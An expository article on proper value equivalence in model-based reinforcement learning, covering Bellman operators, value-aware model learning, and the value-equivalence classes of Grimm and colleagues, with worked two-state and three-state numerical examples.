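# Proper value equivalence and the set of policies a learned world model is tested against

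## Planning with a learned model: the background

Proper value equivalence is a standard from reinforcement learning theory for judging whether a learned model of an environment is good enough to plan with. A model meets the standard when every policy in a chosen set has the same long-run value in the model as in the environment, even if the model is wrong in other ways. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns from rewards how to act over a sequence of steps. Some agents learn only which actions tend to lead to reward. Others also learn a model of their environment and use it to try out courses of action, so their designers must decide how accurate the model has to be. A perfect model is usually out of reach, and it is more than the agent needs. What the model must get right depends on which policies the agent will evaluate.

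### States, actions, rewards and policies

The usual mathematical description of an agent's environment is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment gives a reward and moves to a next state s′. Two functions fully describe the environment: r(s, a), the true expected reward for taking action a in state s, and p(s′ | s, a), the true probability that s′ comes next. "Markov" means that both depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached s.

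A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying each reward by γ once for every step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one step from now and about 0.35 if it comes ten steps from now. Discounting also keeps the total finite when rewards continue forever. At the same γ, a reward of 1 at every step, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

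A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, while a stochastic one may randomise. "Policy" on its own means a stationary policy, one that does not change over time. This is an idealisation, because a learning agent follows one stationary policy for a while, then revises it and follows another, so its policy over the whole period is not stationary.

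### The two-state example

Take a problem with two states, "open" and "end", and γ = 0.9.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | finish | 1 | end |
| open | continue | 0.8 | open with probability 0.5, otherwise end |
| end | any | 0 | end, for ever |

The agent can choose "finish", which gives the larger reward and ends the episode, or "continue", which gives a smaller reward and a 50% chance of facing the same choice again.

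Which is better? The answer calls for a value function. The value function of a policy π, v_π for short, gives for each state the expected discounted sum of future rewards when the agent starts there and follows π:

v_π(s) = expected value of (R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …), starting from s

where R₀ is the first reward, R₁ the second, and so on. The value of "end" is 0 under every policy, so only "open" takes any work.

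An agent that always finishes collects 1 and then nothing, so its value at "open" is 1.

An agent that always continues collects a reward of 0.8 at once. With probability 0.5 it is back in "open" a step later and collects another 0.8, which is discounted by a factor of 0.9, so the second reward adds 0.45 × 0.8 to the expected total. The third adds 0.45² × 0.8, and the series sums to 0.8/(1 − 0.45) = 0.8/0.55 ≈ 1.455. Solving an equation for x, the value of "open", is quicker. After one step the agent is either back in "open", where the value is again x, or in "end", where it is 0. So x = 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 × x, which also gives x ≈ 1.455.

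The third policy flips a fair coin at every visit to "open". Its expected immediate reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. It returns to "open" with probability 0.25, because the coin must land on "continue" and the environment must then lead back to "open". So x = 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.25 × x, which gives x = 0.9/0.775 ≈ 1.161.

That last figure is lower than the midpoint between 1 and 1.455, which is about 1.227. An agent that flipped the coin once, at the start, and then kept to the result would average 1.227. Flipping again at each visit gives a different average because the probability of continuing affects both the immediate reward and the chance of reaching the next flip. For an agent that continues with probability c, the value at "open" is (1 − 0.2c)/(1 − 0.45c), which is not linear in c. This value rises steadily from c = 0 to c = 1, so "always continue" is the optimal policy, the one with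 the highest value in every state.

### The Bellman operator and its fixed point

The shortcut with x works in any Markov decision process, and the tool that generalises it is the Bellman operator of a policy, T_π. It takes any guess v at the value of each state and returns a revised guess, made up of the immediate reward plus the discounted guess for wherever the agent lands:

(T_π v)(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) × ( r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) )

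The outer sum averages over the actions that the policy might take, the inner one over the states that might follow.

For "always continue", with the guess for "end" at 0, the update at "open" is 0.8 + 0.45 × (current guess). Starting from 0, successive updates give 0.8, 1.16, 1.322, 1.395 and 1.428, approaching 1.455. Starting from 10, they give 5.3, 3.185 and 2.233, approaching the same number. If two guesses differ by at most d in any state, they differ by at most γd after one update, because the update adds the same rewards to both and multiplies their predictions for the next state by γ. Repeated updates therefore remove the effect of the starting guess. Each policy's operator thus has exactly one fixed point, a function that the update leaves unchanged, which is v_π.

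Computing v_π for a given policy is called policy evaluation. To find a good policy, an agent can alternate between evaluating its current policy and improving it, or it can use value iteration, which combines the two steps by taking the best action inside each update. In the two-state example, value iteration starts with estimates of 0, so "finish" has the higher value in the first update (1 against 0.8). The estimate for "open" is then 1, which raises the value of "continue" to 0.8 + 0.45 = 1.25 in the second update, and "continue" stays ahead from then on.

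### Putting a model in the environment's place

In reinforcement learning, the agent does not know r and p, which the calculations above require. A model-free agent estimates values directly from experience. A model-based agent uses its experience to learn an approximate reward function r̃ and approximate transition probabilities p̃, and the pair (r̃, p̃) is its model. (Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that the word means something different in economics, where a model specifies preferences, beliefs and an equilibrium concept.) Planning then means running the calculations above with r̃ and p̃ in place of r and p. The model has its own Bellman operator T̃_π for each policy π, and the operator's fixed point, ṽ_π, is the value the policy would have if the model were correct. Planning is useful because it lets an agent evaluate a policy it has never followed.

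Suppose an agent in the two-state example has learned everything correctly except the probability that "continue" leads back to "open", which it estimates at 0.4 instead of 0.5. In its model, "always continue" is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.36) = 1.25. This is about 0.2 too low but still more than the 1 it would get by finishing at once, so the agent plans to continue and loses nothing. If it estimates the probability at 0.1, "always continue" appears to be worth only 0.8/0.91 ≈ 0.879. The agent then finishes at once and gets 1, when always continuing would have been worth 1.455. It makes this mistake whenever its estimate is below 2/9. The harm from a prediction error therefore depends on how the error affects the comparison between policies, and its size alone is a poor guide.

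### Why predicting everything can be wasteful

The conventional way to learn p̃ is maximum likelihood estimation, which does not take this into account. It picks, from the models the agent can represent, the one that makes the recorded transitions most probable. With plenty of data, this amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The model is trained to predict every feature of the next state, whether or not any reward depends on it.

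Training a model to minimize KL divergence from the true dynamics works well when the model can be made very accurate. In *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning*, Farahmand (2018) shows that the error in the expected value of the next state is at most √(2 × KL divergence) times the largest absolute value that the value function takes, so the error goes to zero as the divergence does. But the bound can be very loose. In Farahmand's extreme case, every state has the same value, so the model gives the right expected value however wrong it is about where the agent will land.

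This looseness becomes a problem when the model's capacity is limited. If "end" in the two-state example were replaced by a thousand states among which the agent wanders forever at reward 0, a likelihood-trained model would have to use parameters to model the wandering, even though all thousand states have the same value. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, give the background of an image as a realistic example of such superfluous detail, and call representing the world in all its complexity "a hopeless endeavor".

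A model short of capacity may also fit the transitions well and get the values wrong. Suppose that some action leads to one of three states, A, B or C, and that the agent's model class has room for only two candidates:

| | A (value 0) | B (value 0) | C (value 10) | Expected value | KL divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Candidate 1 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
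| Candidate 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.78 |

Given enough data, maximum likelihood selects Candidate 1, which halves the expected value. Candidate 2 badly confuses A with B, but because the two are worth the same, it gets the expected value exactly right. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) prove more generally that even when the agent can represent a model that handles the relevant policies and functions perfectly, the maximum-likelihood estimate may be a different model.

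### From value-aware learning to value equivalence

The remedy is to score a model by the errors it causes in value. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, called a purely probabilistic loss "an overkill" and proposed what became known as value-aware model learning. For a function v, the loss at a state and action is

( Σ_s′ ( p(s′ | s, a) − p̃(s′ | s, a) ) v(s′) )²

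averaged over states and actions. Candidate 1 scores 0.25 on it and Candidate 2 scores 0. If the rewards are right and the loss is zero everywhere, a Bellman update of v computed in the model is the very update that the environment would give. The trouble is circular, as *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes: the loss needs the value function, and the agent wanted the model in order to find the value function.

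Farahmand and colleagues avoided this circularity by minimising the largest error that any function in a family of candidate value functions could expose, which is generally a difficult optimisation. In 2018 Farahmand replaced the worst case with the functions that value iteration produces, so each round fits the model to the current value estimate and then uses the model to compute the next one. Grimm and colleagues (2020) defined a relation between models instead of a training loss. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions, if their Bellman updates agree on all of them. They suggested that this principle lay behind several successful systems, including DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero. Grimm and colleagues (2021) dropped the set of functions and required only that the models give each policy in the set the same value function, which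 is proper value equivalence. *Approximate Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and Singh, 2022) then allowed for error, since no agent meets an exact requirement in practice.

There is some experimental support for the claim about capacity. Grimm and colleagues (2020) gathered data with a policy that picked actions at random, then fitted one model by maximum likelihood and another by value equivalence. They planned a policy in each model, ran both policies in the real environment, and repeated the experiment with models of different capacity. In two small standard tasks, a grid of four rooms and a game of catching a falling object, the value-equivalent models did better in every comparison, and the gap was widest when capacity was lowest. Those runs used the true value functions of randomly generated policies, which a learning agent would not have. But value equivalence also did much better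 with functions that the agent could represent, including in tests with neural networks on the task of balancing a pole on a cart.

In all of these experiments, Grimm and colleagues varied the functions but applied the requirement to every policy. Restricting the policies too could save more capacity. In the two-state example, the model that puts the return probability at 0.1 gives "always finish" the correct value of exactly 1, because an agent that always finishes never uses the faulty probability. But the model's value for "always continue" is off by more than half a point, and planning with the model selects the wrong action. This raises the question of which policies a model must get right, and what happens if the agent adopts another.

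## Value equivalence relative to chosen policies and functions

Value equivalence, as Grimm and colleagues defined it in 2020, depends on a set of policies Π and a set V of functions, each of which assigns a number to every state. In symbols, two models are value equivalent for Π and V if

T_π v = T̃_π v for every policy π in Π and every function v in V

where T_π is the Bellman operator of one model and T̃_π that of the other. The environment's true rewards and probabilities count as a model here, and the comparison that matters is usually between them and what the agent has learned.

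The functions in V are estimates of future value that the agent might update during planning. They need not be the true value function of any policy. An agent that starts planning from an estimate of 0 everywhere updates that estimate, then updates each new estimate in turn, so V may have to include all of these estimates.

In the two-state example, suppose the agent already knows that "end" gives no reward and lasts forever. Let Π contain only "always continue", and let V contain only the function that is 1 at "open" and 0 at "end". The environment's update at "open" is 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.25. A model with a reward of 0.89 for continuing and a return probability of 0.4 also gives 0.89 + 0.9 × 0.4 × 1 = 1.25. Its reward and return probability are both wrong, but it is value equivalent to the environment for this Π and V. The same is true of every other model in which the reward plus 0.9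 times the return probability is 1.25.

Value equivalence is an equivalence relation because every model matches itself, a match holds in both directions, and two models that match a third also match each other. It therefore divides all models into classes that do not overlap. M(Π, V) denotes the set of models in the environment's class that the agent can represent. An agent that only applies the policies in Π to the functions in V would get the same results from any model in M(Π, V), so its designer can choose the one that is easiest to represent or learn.

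### How larger sets shrink the class

A model must satisfy one equation per state for each pairing of a policy with a function. Adding policies or functions adds equations, so the set of models that satisfy all of them can only shrink or stay the same.

If V also contains the function that is 0 everywhere, the reward for continuing must be exactly 0.8, because the update of this function is just the immediate reward. By the earlier equation, the return probability must then be 0.5, so the model is correct about "continue". It can still be wrong about "finish", because no policy in Π ever takes that action. A model that sets the reward for finishing to 100 would pass the test, and an agent that planned with it would finish at once. If Π also includes "always finish", the same two functions determine the reward and the transition for that action too, and only the true model passes.

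In any environment, only the true model passes every test once Π contains all policies and V all functions. For a policy that takes action a in state s, the Bellman update of the zero function gives r(s, a) at s. The update of a function that is 1 at one state s′ and 0 elsewhere gives r(s, a) + γp(s′ | s, a), which determines the transition probability if γ > 0. A model that matches all these updates therefore has the correct rewards and transition probabilities. The true model passes every test whatever Π and V contain, so it belongs to every class, provided that the agent can represent it.

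If the agent cannot represent the environment's true model, the class for all policies and all functions is empty. Smaller sets of policies and functions may still leave some models in the class. Suppose an agent can represent only deterministic models, so that "continue" leads back to "open" either always or never. For the policy "always continue" and the function that is 1 at "open", two of its models are exact, one with a reward of 1.25 and no return to "open", and one with a reward of 0.35 and certain return. If the zero function is added to V, neither is exact. Adding requirements can therefore leave an agent of limited capacity without an exact model. The class for all policies and all functions shrinks to a single model because updates are tested on every function. Grimm and colleagues showed in 2021 that many models can remain even with all policies included, if they only have to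 match the policies' own value functions.

### What a few functions and policies already cover

Some additions to Π and V don't make the test stricter, because any model that passes the existing tests also passes the new ones. Suppose an environment has three states and the model's rewards are correct. A function can be written as a list of its values, so (1, 0, 0) is 1 at state 1 and 0 elsewhere. The expected value of (1, 0, 0) at the next state is the probability of landing in state 1, and the expected value of (0, 1, 0) is the probability of landing in state 2. A model that gets both right also gets (5, 2, 0) right, because the expected value of that function is five times the first probability plus twice the second. The span of V is the set of all functions made by multiplying members of V by constants and adding the results. Grimm and colleagues prove that a model that is value equivalent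 for V is value equivalent for its whole span.

Their statement needs a qualification when the model's rewards may be wrong. The model with reward 0.89 and return probability 0.4 agrees with the environment on the function that is 1 at "open". If that function is doubled, the environment's update becomes 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7, while the model's becomes 0.89 + 0.72 = 1.61. Doubling the function doubles the expected future value but not the immediate reward, so the errors no longer cancel. In *Approximate Value Equivalence*, Grimm and colleagues restate the result for combinations whose coefficients sum to 1, and this version holds for any rewards. Including the zero function in V restores the full span, because that function can take whatever coefficient brings the total to 1.

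Policies combine more freely than functions because a Bellman update at a state depends only on what the policy does in that state. Suppose an agent can go left or right in each of two states, A and B, and its model handles "always left" and "always right" correctly. A third policy, which goes left in A and right in B, is not a fixed mixture of the first two. But its update matches that of "always left" at A and "always right" at B, so the model handles it correctly too. The pointwise span of Π consists of all combinations of its policies whose coefficients may differ from state to state, and value equivalence for Π extends to every policy in this span.

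A small set of policies can therefore represent all policies. The set contains, for each action, the policy that chooses that action in every state. In each state, any policy, deterministic or stochastic, is a weighted average of these |A| policies, where |A| is the number of actions. For example, a grid with 68 states and four actions has 4⁶⁸ deterministic policies, about 10⁴¹, but only four are needed to represent them all.

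The covering policies can also be stochastic. Suppose one policy in the two-state example finishes with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4. Three times the first minus twice the second is "always finish", since 3 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 1. A model that is exactly right about these two similar policies is therefore right about every policy, although small errors in the two updates could grow up to fivefold in the combination.

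Testing a model against a single policy is not enough when there are two actions. Let Π contain only the policy that flips a fair coin at "open", and suppose the model gives a reward of 1.2 instead of 1 for finishing and 0.6 instead of 0.8 for continuing. Under the coin flip, the two errors cancel for every possible function, so adding functions to V cannot reveal them. But in the model, finishing is worth 1.2 and always continuing is worth only 0.6/0.55 ≈ 1.09, so the agent wrongly chooses to finish.

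All of this concerns order-one value equivalence, which tests a single Bellman update. A single update uses the policy's probabilities only once, so the update for the coin flip is the average of the updates for "finish" and "continue". Repeated updates multiply the probabilities together, so the coin flip's value function is not the average of the value functions for "finish" and "continue".

### Counting the freedom that remains

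Grimm and colleagues also put a figure on how fast the class shrinks. They assume that the agent knows the rewards, so that only the transition probabilities are open, and they measure the class by its dimension, which is roughly how many numbers in the model one can still vary independently. With |S| states, m pointwise independent policies and k linearly independent functions, they give the bound

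dimension ≤ |S| × (|S||A| − mk)

The number of constraints on the model is the number of policies times the number of functions, because the model must give the correct Bellman update for every function under every policy. With two policies, each additional function therefore adds two constraints instead of one.

With three states and two actions, a transition model has six distributions, one for each state-action pair. Each distribution has two free numbers because its three probabilities must sum to one, so an unrestricted model has 12. For two policies and two functions, the bound is 3 × (6 − 4) = 6, which suggests that up to half of the model's degrees of freedom may remain.

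In fact, two policies and two functions can be enough to rule out every model except the true one. Grimm and colleagues do not show this by a direct count, but it can be done as follows. If the two policies differ in every state, the model must give the correct expected value of both functions for each action separately. For any one state and action, this gives two equations in three unknown probabilities, and the requirement that the probabilities sum to one gives a third. If the two functions are independent of each other and of the constant functions (those with the same value in every state), the three equations have exactly one solution. For example, the functions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) fix the probabilities of states 1 and 2, and state 3 gets the rest. The same holds for all six distributions, so only the true model remains.

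The difference arises because the proof starts from a table of 18 arbitrary numbers and subtracts the 12 equations that the policies and functions impose, but not the six that make the probabilities sum to one. The bound is therefore too high for most choices of functions. The direct count below assumes that the policies are independent in every state, that the functions are independent of each other and of the constants, and that every true probability is above zero.

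| Policies (m) | Functions (k) | Bound on the dimension | Free numbers left by the direct count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18 | 12 |
| 1 | 1 | 15 | 9 |
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 |

With two policies, the bound is exact if one of the functions is a constant. A constant function does not constrain the transitions, since every model gives it the right expected value. Two functions, one of them constant, therefore constrain the model only as much as the other function alone, and six numbers stay free. With a single policy, six numbers stay free however many functions V contains, because data for one fixed mixture of two actions cannot separate the effects of each action.

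The bound also fails for some sets of policies that its wording allows. Grimm and colleagues call policies pointwise independent if none of them lies in the pointwise span of the others, and two policies meet this condition if they differ in just one state. But the proof needs the policies to be independent in every state, and two policies cover all the others only if they differ in every state. If two policies agree in two of the three states and are tested on three independent functions, the bound is 0. Yet in each state where the policies agree, the tests cover only one mixture of actions and leave two numbers free, so four numbers remain free in all.

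### A value-equivalent model that maximum likelihood misses

When the agent cannot represent the true model, the training objective determines which of the available models it learns. The supplement to the 2020 paper by Grimm and colleagues gives an example with three states and two actions, a and b. The agent receives a reward of 1 each time it arrives in state 1 and no reward otherwise. From states 2 and 3, both actions lead to state 1. From state 1, the outcome depends on the action, and the agent does best by staying there as often as possible.

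For each action taken in state 1, the agent's models must assign equal probabilities to states 1 and 3. A single number θ, the probability of state 2, therefore determines the whole distribution, which is (1 − θ)/2, θ, (1 − θ)/2 for states 1, 2 and 3.

States 2 and 3 have the same value under every policy, because both lead straight back to state 1. Planning depends only on the probability of staying in state 1, so V can consist of the single function (1, 0, 0). Maximum likelihood instead sets θ to the true probability of state 2, because models of this kind split the remaining probability evenly regardless of the data.

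Suppose first that action a leads to states 1, 2 and 3 with true probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Maximum likelihood picks θ = 0.4, which puts the probability of staying in state 1 at 0.3. Setting θ = 0 would give probabilities of 0.5, 0 and 0.5, which are wrong for states 2 and 3 but exactly right for staying in state 1. The agent could therefore have represented a value-equivalent model, but maximum likelihood selected a different one. Grimm and colleagues show that this class contains a value-equivalent model whenever neither action has more than a 0.5 chance of staying in state 1.

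They then choose probabilities for which no exact model is available:

| | Action a: states 1, 2, 3 | Action b: states 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.6, 0.4, 0.0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Value equivalence | 0.5, 0.0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |

Minimizing the value-equivalence objective gives 0.5, the closest value to 0.6 that the model class allows, and an agent planning with the resulting model correctly prefers a. The maximum-likelihood model gives 0.4 for b and 0.3 for a, so an agent planning with it prefers b. At γ = 0.9, always choosing a is worth about 7.06 from state 1 and always choosing b about 6.10, so an agent that chooses b loses about 14% of the attainable value.

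The advantage depends on V suiting the task. The value-equivalent model gives action a no chance of leading to state 2, but in the environment it does so 40% of the time. If the designer moved the reward from state 1 to state 2, that probability would become crucial, and only the maximum-likelihood model would have it right. Grimm and colleagues describe maximum likelihood as a compromise across all policies and all functions. Such a compromise is reasonable when the model's later use is unknown.

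### Finding functions without solving the problem first

The function that mattered was easy to identify in the three-state example, but the designer generally does not know in advance which functions planning will produce. Grimm and colleagues therefore suggest looking for structure in the problem or the agent.

In the three-state example, if planning starts from 0 everywhere, every update gives states 2 and 3 the same number, so all the guesses have the form (x, y, y), whichever policies the agent tries. Grimm and colleagues prove that if every policy's update keeps functions in a given set within that set, and the model is value equivalent on the set for all policies, then planning with the model from any function in the set reaches the same solution as planning with the true model. Such a set always exists, because one can enlarge it until no update leads out of it. The theorem is useful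 when the set is small, but an agent may not be able to tell beforehand whether it is.

Structure in the agent is easier to exploit because the designer chose it. Many agents represent value functions as weighted sums of a fixed list of features. V can then be that list, since its span contains every value function the agent can represent. For example, an agent might group states into clusters and give each cluster a single value. Two models with the same rewards and the same transition probabilities between clusters are equivalent for this agent, so it gains nothing from a model that predicts where in a cluster it will land. Neural networks have no such list, and Grimm and colleagues instead sampled functions that a network can represent.

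### The experiments against maximum likelihood

The experiments tested both ways of choosing V on three small tasks. Value-equivalent models outperformed maximum-likelihood ones, most clearly at low capacity. Grimm and colleagues give the details in their supplement.

| Task | States | Actions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch | 250 | 3: move the paddle left, right or not at all | 1 for intercepting the ball |
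| Four rooms | 68 | 4: directions, with the intended move happening 90% of the time | 1 for entering a corner square |
| Cart-pole | continuous, 5 numbers | 3: push the cart left, right or not at all | cosine of the pole's angle |

In each task, the random policy collected a million transitions. For Π, the experimenters used one policy per action, which covers all policies. Training for value equivalence minimises the value-aware loss, summed over the functions in V, using averages from the data in place of expected values.

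The experimenters limited the model's capacity by restricting its rank. In catch and four rooms, a model of rank k first assigns the current state a probability of belonging to each of k intermediate categories, then predicts the next state from the category alone. At rank 20 in catch, this takes 10,000 table entries per action, compared with 62,500 for a full transition table. The ranks ran from 20 to 250 in catch and from 18 to 68 in four rooms, so the largest models could represent the environment exactly. For cart-pole, the experimenters restricted the rank of the weight matrices inside a neural network.

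In one series of runs on catch and four rooms, V consisted of the true value functions of between 3 and 40 randomly drawn deterministic policies. In another, V consisted of functions that marked which cluster a state belonged to, with up to 250 clusters in catch and 60 in four rooms. For cart-pole, V consisted of neural networks with random weights. A fixed set would have needed to be large to work well, so Grimm and colleagues drew five new random networks at every training step.

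The paper reports the scores only as plots, with error bars over 30 runs for the main results. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain why maximum likelihood did worse. A million transitions in catch come to about 1,300 per state-action pair, enough for maximum likelihood to do well when the model has the capacity to fit the data. The experiments therefore provide good evidence about limited capacity but little about agents that have seen only a small part of their environment.

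The runs with clusters and with neural networks were also fairly undemanding tests of the models. Grimm and colleagues took states and actions from real experience and replaced only the reward and the next state with the model's predictions. The model thus always predicted a single step from a state that had really occurred, so its errors could not build up over a long imagined sequence. The runs with true value functions were more demanding in this respect, because the agent ran value iteration to convergence inside the model.

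In their 2022 experiments, Grimm and colleagues found that an agent with limited capacity sometimes performed better with a model that was more accurate on a smaller set of functions V than with one that was less accurate on a larger set.

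## Proper value equivalence: matching value functions only

Order-one value equivalence requires the designer to choose both the functions in V and the policies in Π, while proper value equivalence requires only the policies. Grimm and colleagues arrived at it in 2021 by requiring a model to match the result of several Bellman updates in a row, but not the intermediate results.

### Order-k value equivalence

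Let T_π^k v be the function that k successive updates under policy π produce from v. At each state it equals the expected discounted reward over the next k steps, plus γ^k times the expected value of v at the state the agent has then reached. A model is order-k value equivalent for Π and V if

T_π^k v = T̃_π^k v for every policy π in Π and every function v in V

The class M^k(Π, V) contains every such model that the agent can represent. With k = 1, this is the class M(Π, V) from the previous section. With k = 2, the model must be right about two steps taken together, but it can be wrong about the first step if the second cancels the error.

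M^k(Π, V) lies inside M^K(Π, V) whenever k divides K and V is closed under Bellman updates, meaning that updating any function in V under any policy in Π gives another function in V. For example, suppose a model matches the environment over two updates, and treat six updates as three batches of two. The first batch turns a function v in V into the same function w in the model and in the environment. Because V is closed, w is also in V, so the model matches the environment over the second batch too, and the same reasoning applies to the third.

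Without closure, a model can match the first update and still give the wrong value for a policy, as the two-state example shows. If "always continue" is the only policy and V contains only the function that is 1 at "open", the earlier model with a reward of 0.89 and a return probability of 0.4 matches the first update, 1.25. But the updated function is not in V, and the second update gives 0.8 + 0.45 × 1.25 ≈ 1.363 in the environment and 0.89 + 0.36 × 1.25 = 1.34 in the model. The gap widens with further updates, and the policy's value converges to 1.391 in the model instead of 1.455.

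### A model in which nothing moves

The condition that k divides K matters too. Grimm and colleagues show this with a ring of states that the agent cycles through forever. In the smallest version, state A gives a reward of 1 and leads to state B, which gives a reward of 0 and leads back to A. There is only one action, so there is only one policy. At γ = 0.9, an agent starting in A receives a reward of 1 every second step, so the value of A is 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.263. An agent starting in B receives the same rewards one step later, so the value of B is 0.9 × 5.263 ≈ 4.737.

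In another model, each state leads only to itself. The reward for staying in a state is the discounted total reward for one full lap of the ring from that state, spread evenly over the steps of the lap. A lap is worth 1 from A and 0.9 from B. Dividing each by 1 + 0.9 gives rewards of 0.526 for staying in A and 0.474 for staying in B. The table compares successive updates, starting from a guess of 0 for every state.

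| Updates | Ring: A, B | Model: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0.526, 0.474 |
| 2 | 1, 0.9 | 1, 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.81, 0.9 | 1.426, 1.284 |
| 4 | 1.81, 1.629 | 1.81, 1.629 |
| Limit | 5.263, 4.737 | 5.263, 4.737 |

The model fails at order one but passes at order two for every starting function, because after two steps the agent in the ring has returned to its starting state and the agent in the model has stayed in place. The order-two class can therefore be strictly larger than the order-one class. But raising the order can also exclude a model, since this one fails at order three and passes again at order four.

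Grimm and colleagues also state without proof that the intersection of the classes for two orders is the class for their greatest common divisor. For orders two and three, that would be the order-one class, which does lie inside both, but the intersection can be larger. Suppose that every reward is zero and that the environment leads from a start state to b and then to a final state, where the agent stays. A model that goes through c instead, when c also leads straight to the final state, predicts the correct state after two steps and after three, so it passes at both orders but fails at order one.

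### Letting the number of updates grow

As k increases, the k updates approach the policy's value function, whatever function they started from. Requiring the model to match this limit gives proper value equivalence (PVE):

M^∞(Π) = the models for which ṽ_π = v_π for every policy π in Π

V has dropped out of the definition because each policy has exactly one value function.

Grimm and colleagues write M^∞(Π) as the limit of the order-k classes for all functions. This should be read as a statement about what the updates converge to, because a model can belong to M^∞(Π) without belonging to any of those classes. In the two-state example, let Π contain only "always continue", and take a model in which continuing pays 1.455 and always leads to "end". This model gives the policy the correct value. Starting from 0, however, its first update is already 1.455, while the environment's updates are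 0.8, 1.16, 1.322 and so on. The gap shrinks by a factor of 0.45 each time but never reaches zero, so the model is outside the order-k class for every finite k.

For this one policy, it is easy to write down the whole class. If "end" is known to be worth nothing, a model gives the right value whenever its reward for continuing equals 1.455 × (1 − 0.9 × return probability):

| Return probability | Reward for continuing | Value of "always continue" |
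|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.455 | 1.455 |
| 0.4 | 0.931 | 1.455 |
| 0.5 (the environment) | 0.8 | 1.455 |
| 1 | 0.145 | 1.455 |

In the last row, as in the model of the ring, the agent stays where it is forever. The same construction works for any single policy in any environment. In the model, every action leaves the state unchanged and gives a reward of 1 − γ times the state's true value under the policy. This model evaluates the policy perfectly but is useless for improving it, because all actions in a state have the same reward and next state.

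### One test for each policy

Checking the definition directly would mean computing the model's value function for every policy in Π. Grimm and colleagues prove that a much simpler test is enough. For any k,

M^∞(Π) = the intersection, over all π in Π, of the classes M^k({π}, {v_π})

A model is proper value equivalent if, for each policy in Π, it passes the order-k test on that policy's true value function.

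The proof takes one policy at a time. Suppose first that the model gives π the right value function, so ṽ_π = v_π. The model's update leaves ṽ_π unchanged, so applying it k times leaves v_π unchanged. The environment's updates also leave v_π unchanged, so the two results agree and the model passes.

For the other direction, suppose that the model passes the order-k test on v_π. Since k updates in the environment leave v_π unchanged, k updates in the model must do so too. Repeated updates in the model, starting from v_π, therefore return to v_π after every k updates. But repeated updates in the model converge to ṽ_π from any starting point, so ṽ_π = v_π. Applying both directions to every policy in Π gives the result.

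With k = 1, the test is a single update. For the model with return probability 0.4, the update gives 0.931 + 0.36 × 1.455 ≈ 1.455, which is the value it started from. The drawback is that the test uses the environment's value functions, which an agent has to estimate from experience.

For a single policy, Grimm and colleagues compare this with the "TD models" that Richard Sutton proposed in 1995. These satisfy the same equation, but their transition weights need not be probabilities multiplied by γ. In the ring, one such model treats a whole lap as one step, so A gives a reward of 1 and leads back to itself with weight 0.81. This gives A the correct value, since 1 + 0.81 × 5.263 ≈ 5.263. The model is not a PVE model, because at γ = 0.9 the weights leaving each state must add up to 0.9.

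### Why testing every pairing is stricter

Let V_Π be the set of value functions of the policies in Π. M^k(Π, V_Π) and M^∞(Π) use the same policies and value functions, but the order-k class pairs every policy with every function in V_Π, while proper value equivalence pairs each policy only with its own. For ten policies whose value functions all differ, the order-k class requires a model to pass 100 tests, and proper value equivalence requires only ten of them. A model that passes all 100 also passes those ten, so M^k(Π, V_Π) lies inside M^∞(Π).

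The difference already appears with two policies. Let Π contain "always finish" and "always continue", whose values at "open" are 1 and 1.455. Consider a model in which finishing pays 1, continuing pays 1.455, and both lead straight to "end". It gives both policies their correct values, so it belongs to M^∞(Π). The order-one test also applies the update for "always continue" to the value function of "always finish". This gives 0.8 + 0.45 × 1 = 1.25 in the environment but 1.455 in the model, so the model fails. If "end" is known, only the true model passes the order-one test here.

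Grimm and colleagues describe M^∞(Π) as "in some sense" the largest of the value-equivalence classes. It contains M^k(Π, V) if V includes the value functions of all the policies in Π, or if V is non-empty and closed under updates. If V is small and meets neither condition, M^k(Π, V) can include models that are not in M^∞(Π), such as the one with reward 0.89 and return probability 0.4.

### What the values of all policies leave open

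Adding policies to Π can only shrink M^∞(Π), but many models can remain even when Π contains every policy. Here is one for the two-state example:

| | Environment | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for finishing | 1 | 0.55 |
| Chance of returning to "open" after finishing | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reward for continuing | 0.8 | 0.44 |
| Chance of returning to "open" after continuing | 0.5 | 0.775 |

Every number in the model is wrong, and finishing leaves the agent in "open" half the time. But for a policy that continues with probability c, the model's value at "open" is (0.55 − 0.11c)/(0.55 − 0.2475c). Dividing top and bottom by 0.55 gives (1 − 0.2c)/(1 − 0.45c), which is the true value for every c. The model's rewards are 45% smaller at each step, but it keeps the agent in "open" for longer, and the two errors cancel. An agent that planned with this model would still choose to continue.

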